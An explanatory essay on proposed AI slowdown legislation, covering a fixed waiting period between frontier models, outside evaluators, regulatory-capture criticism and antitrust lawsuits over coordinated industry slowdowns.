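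Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 but opposes a general pause. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would begin with American companies. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

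The waiting period works like the gap a driver leaves behind the car in front. It gives people time to react to what they find in one model before its successor arrives. That would matter most if AI systems began designing their successors, because the time between models could otherwise become much shorter. But the length of a fixed wait doesn't depend on what testers find, so ninety days may be too long for a model that turns out to be safe and too short for one whose faults nobody understands. If the wait were too short, officials would have to use their power to block training, which would help only if they used it quickly.

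Axios reported in December that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had supported the September call, and that Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture." The charge fits the plan's risk assessments and outside tests better than its waiting period. Assessments and tests have fixed costs, which large companies can more easily afford. A waiting period mainly delays whoever has the strongest model and gives everyone else time to catch up. The leaders may therefore have good reason to want it to apply to all of them, but it is a poor way to keep small competitors out. It also does nothing about a foreign laboratory that doesn't wait.

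Companies that slow down together without a law also risk antitrust lawsuits. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

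Companies often ask publicly for laws that would bind their whole industry, which is different from secretly agreeing to limit production. But the subscribers' worry is reasonable, because if competitors agree to release better products more slowly, customers lose something and the companies may save a great deal of money. A law ordering every company to slow down would not rely on such an agreement. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint body for safety standards by early 2027. It could face similar suspicion if its standards delayed new models.

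The brakes in Schumpeter's comparison were restraints of trade, and he admitted that a cartel might use them to sabotage progress. Similarly, an agreement between companies to slow AI could protect the public or only the companies. Outside evaluators with access to the models could help determine which by checking whether the danger the companies cited was real and whether they sped up again once it had passed.
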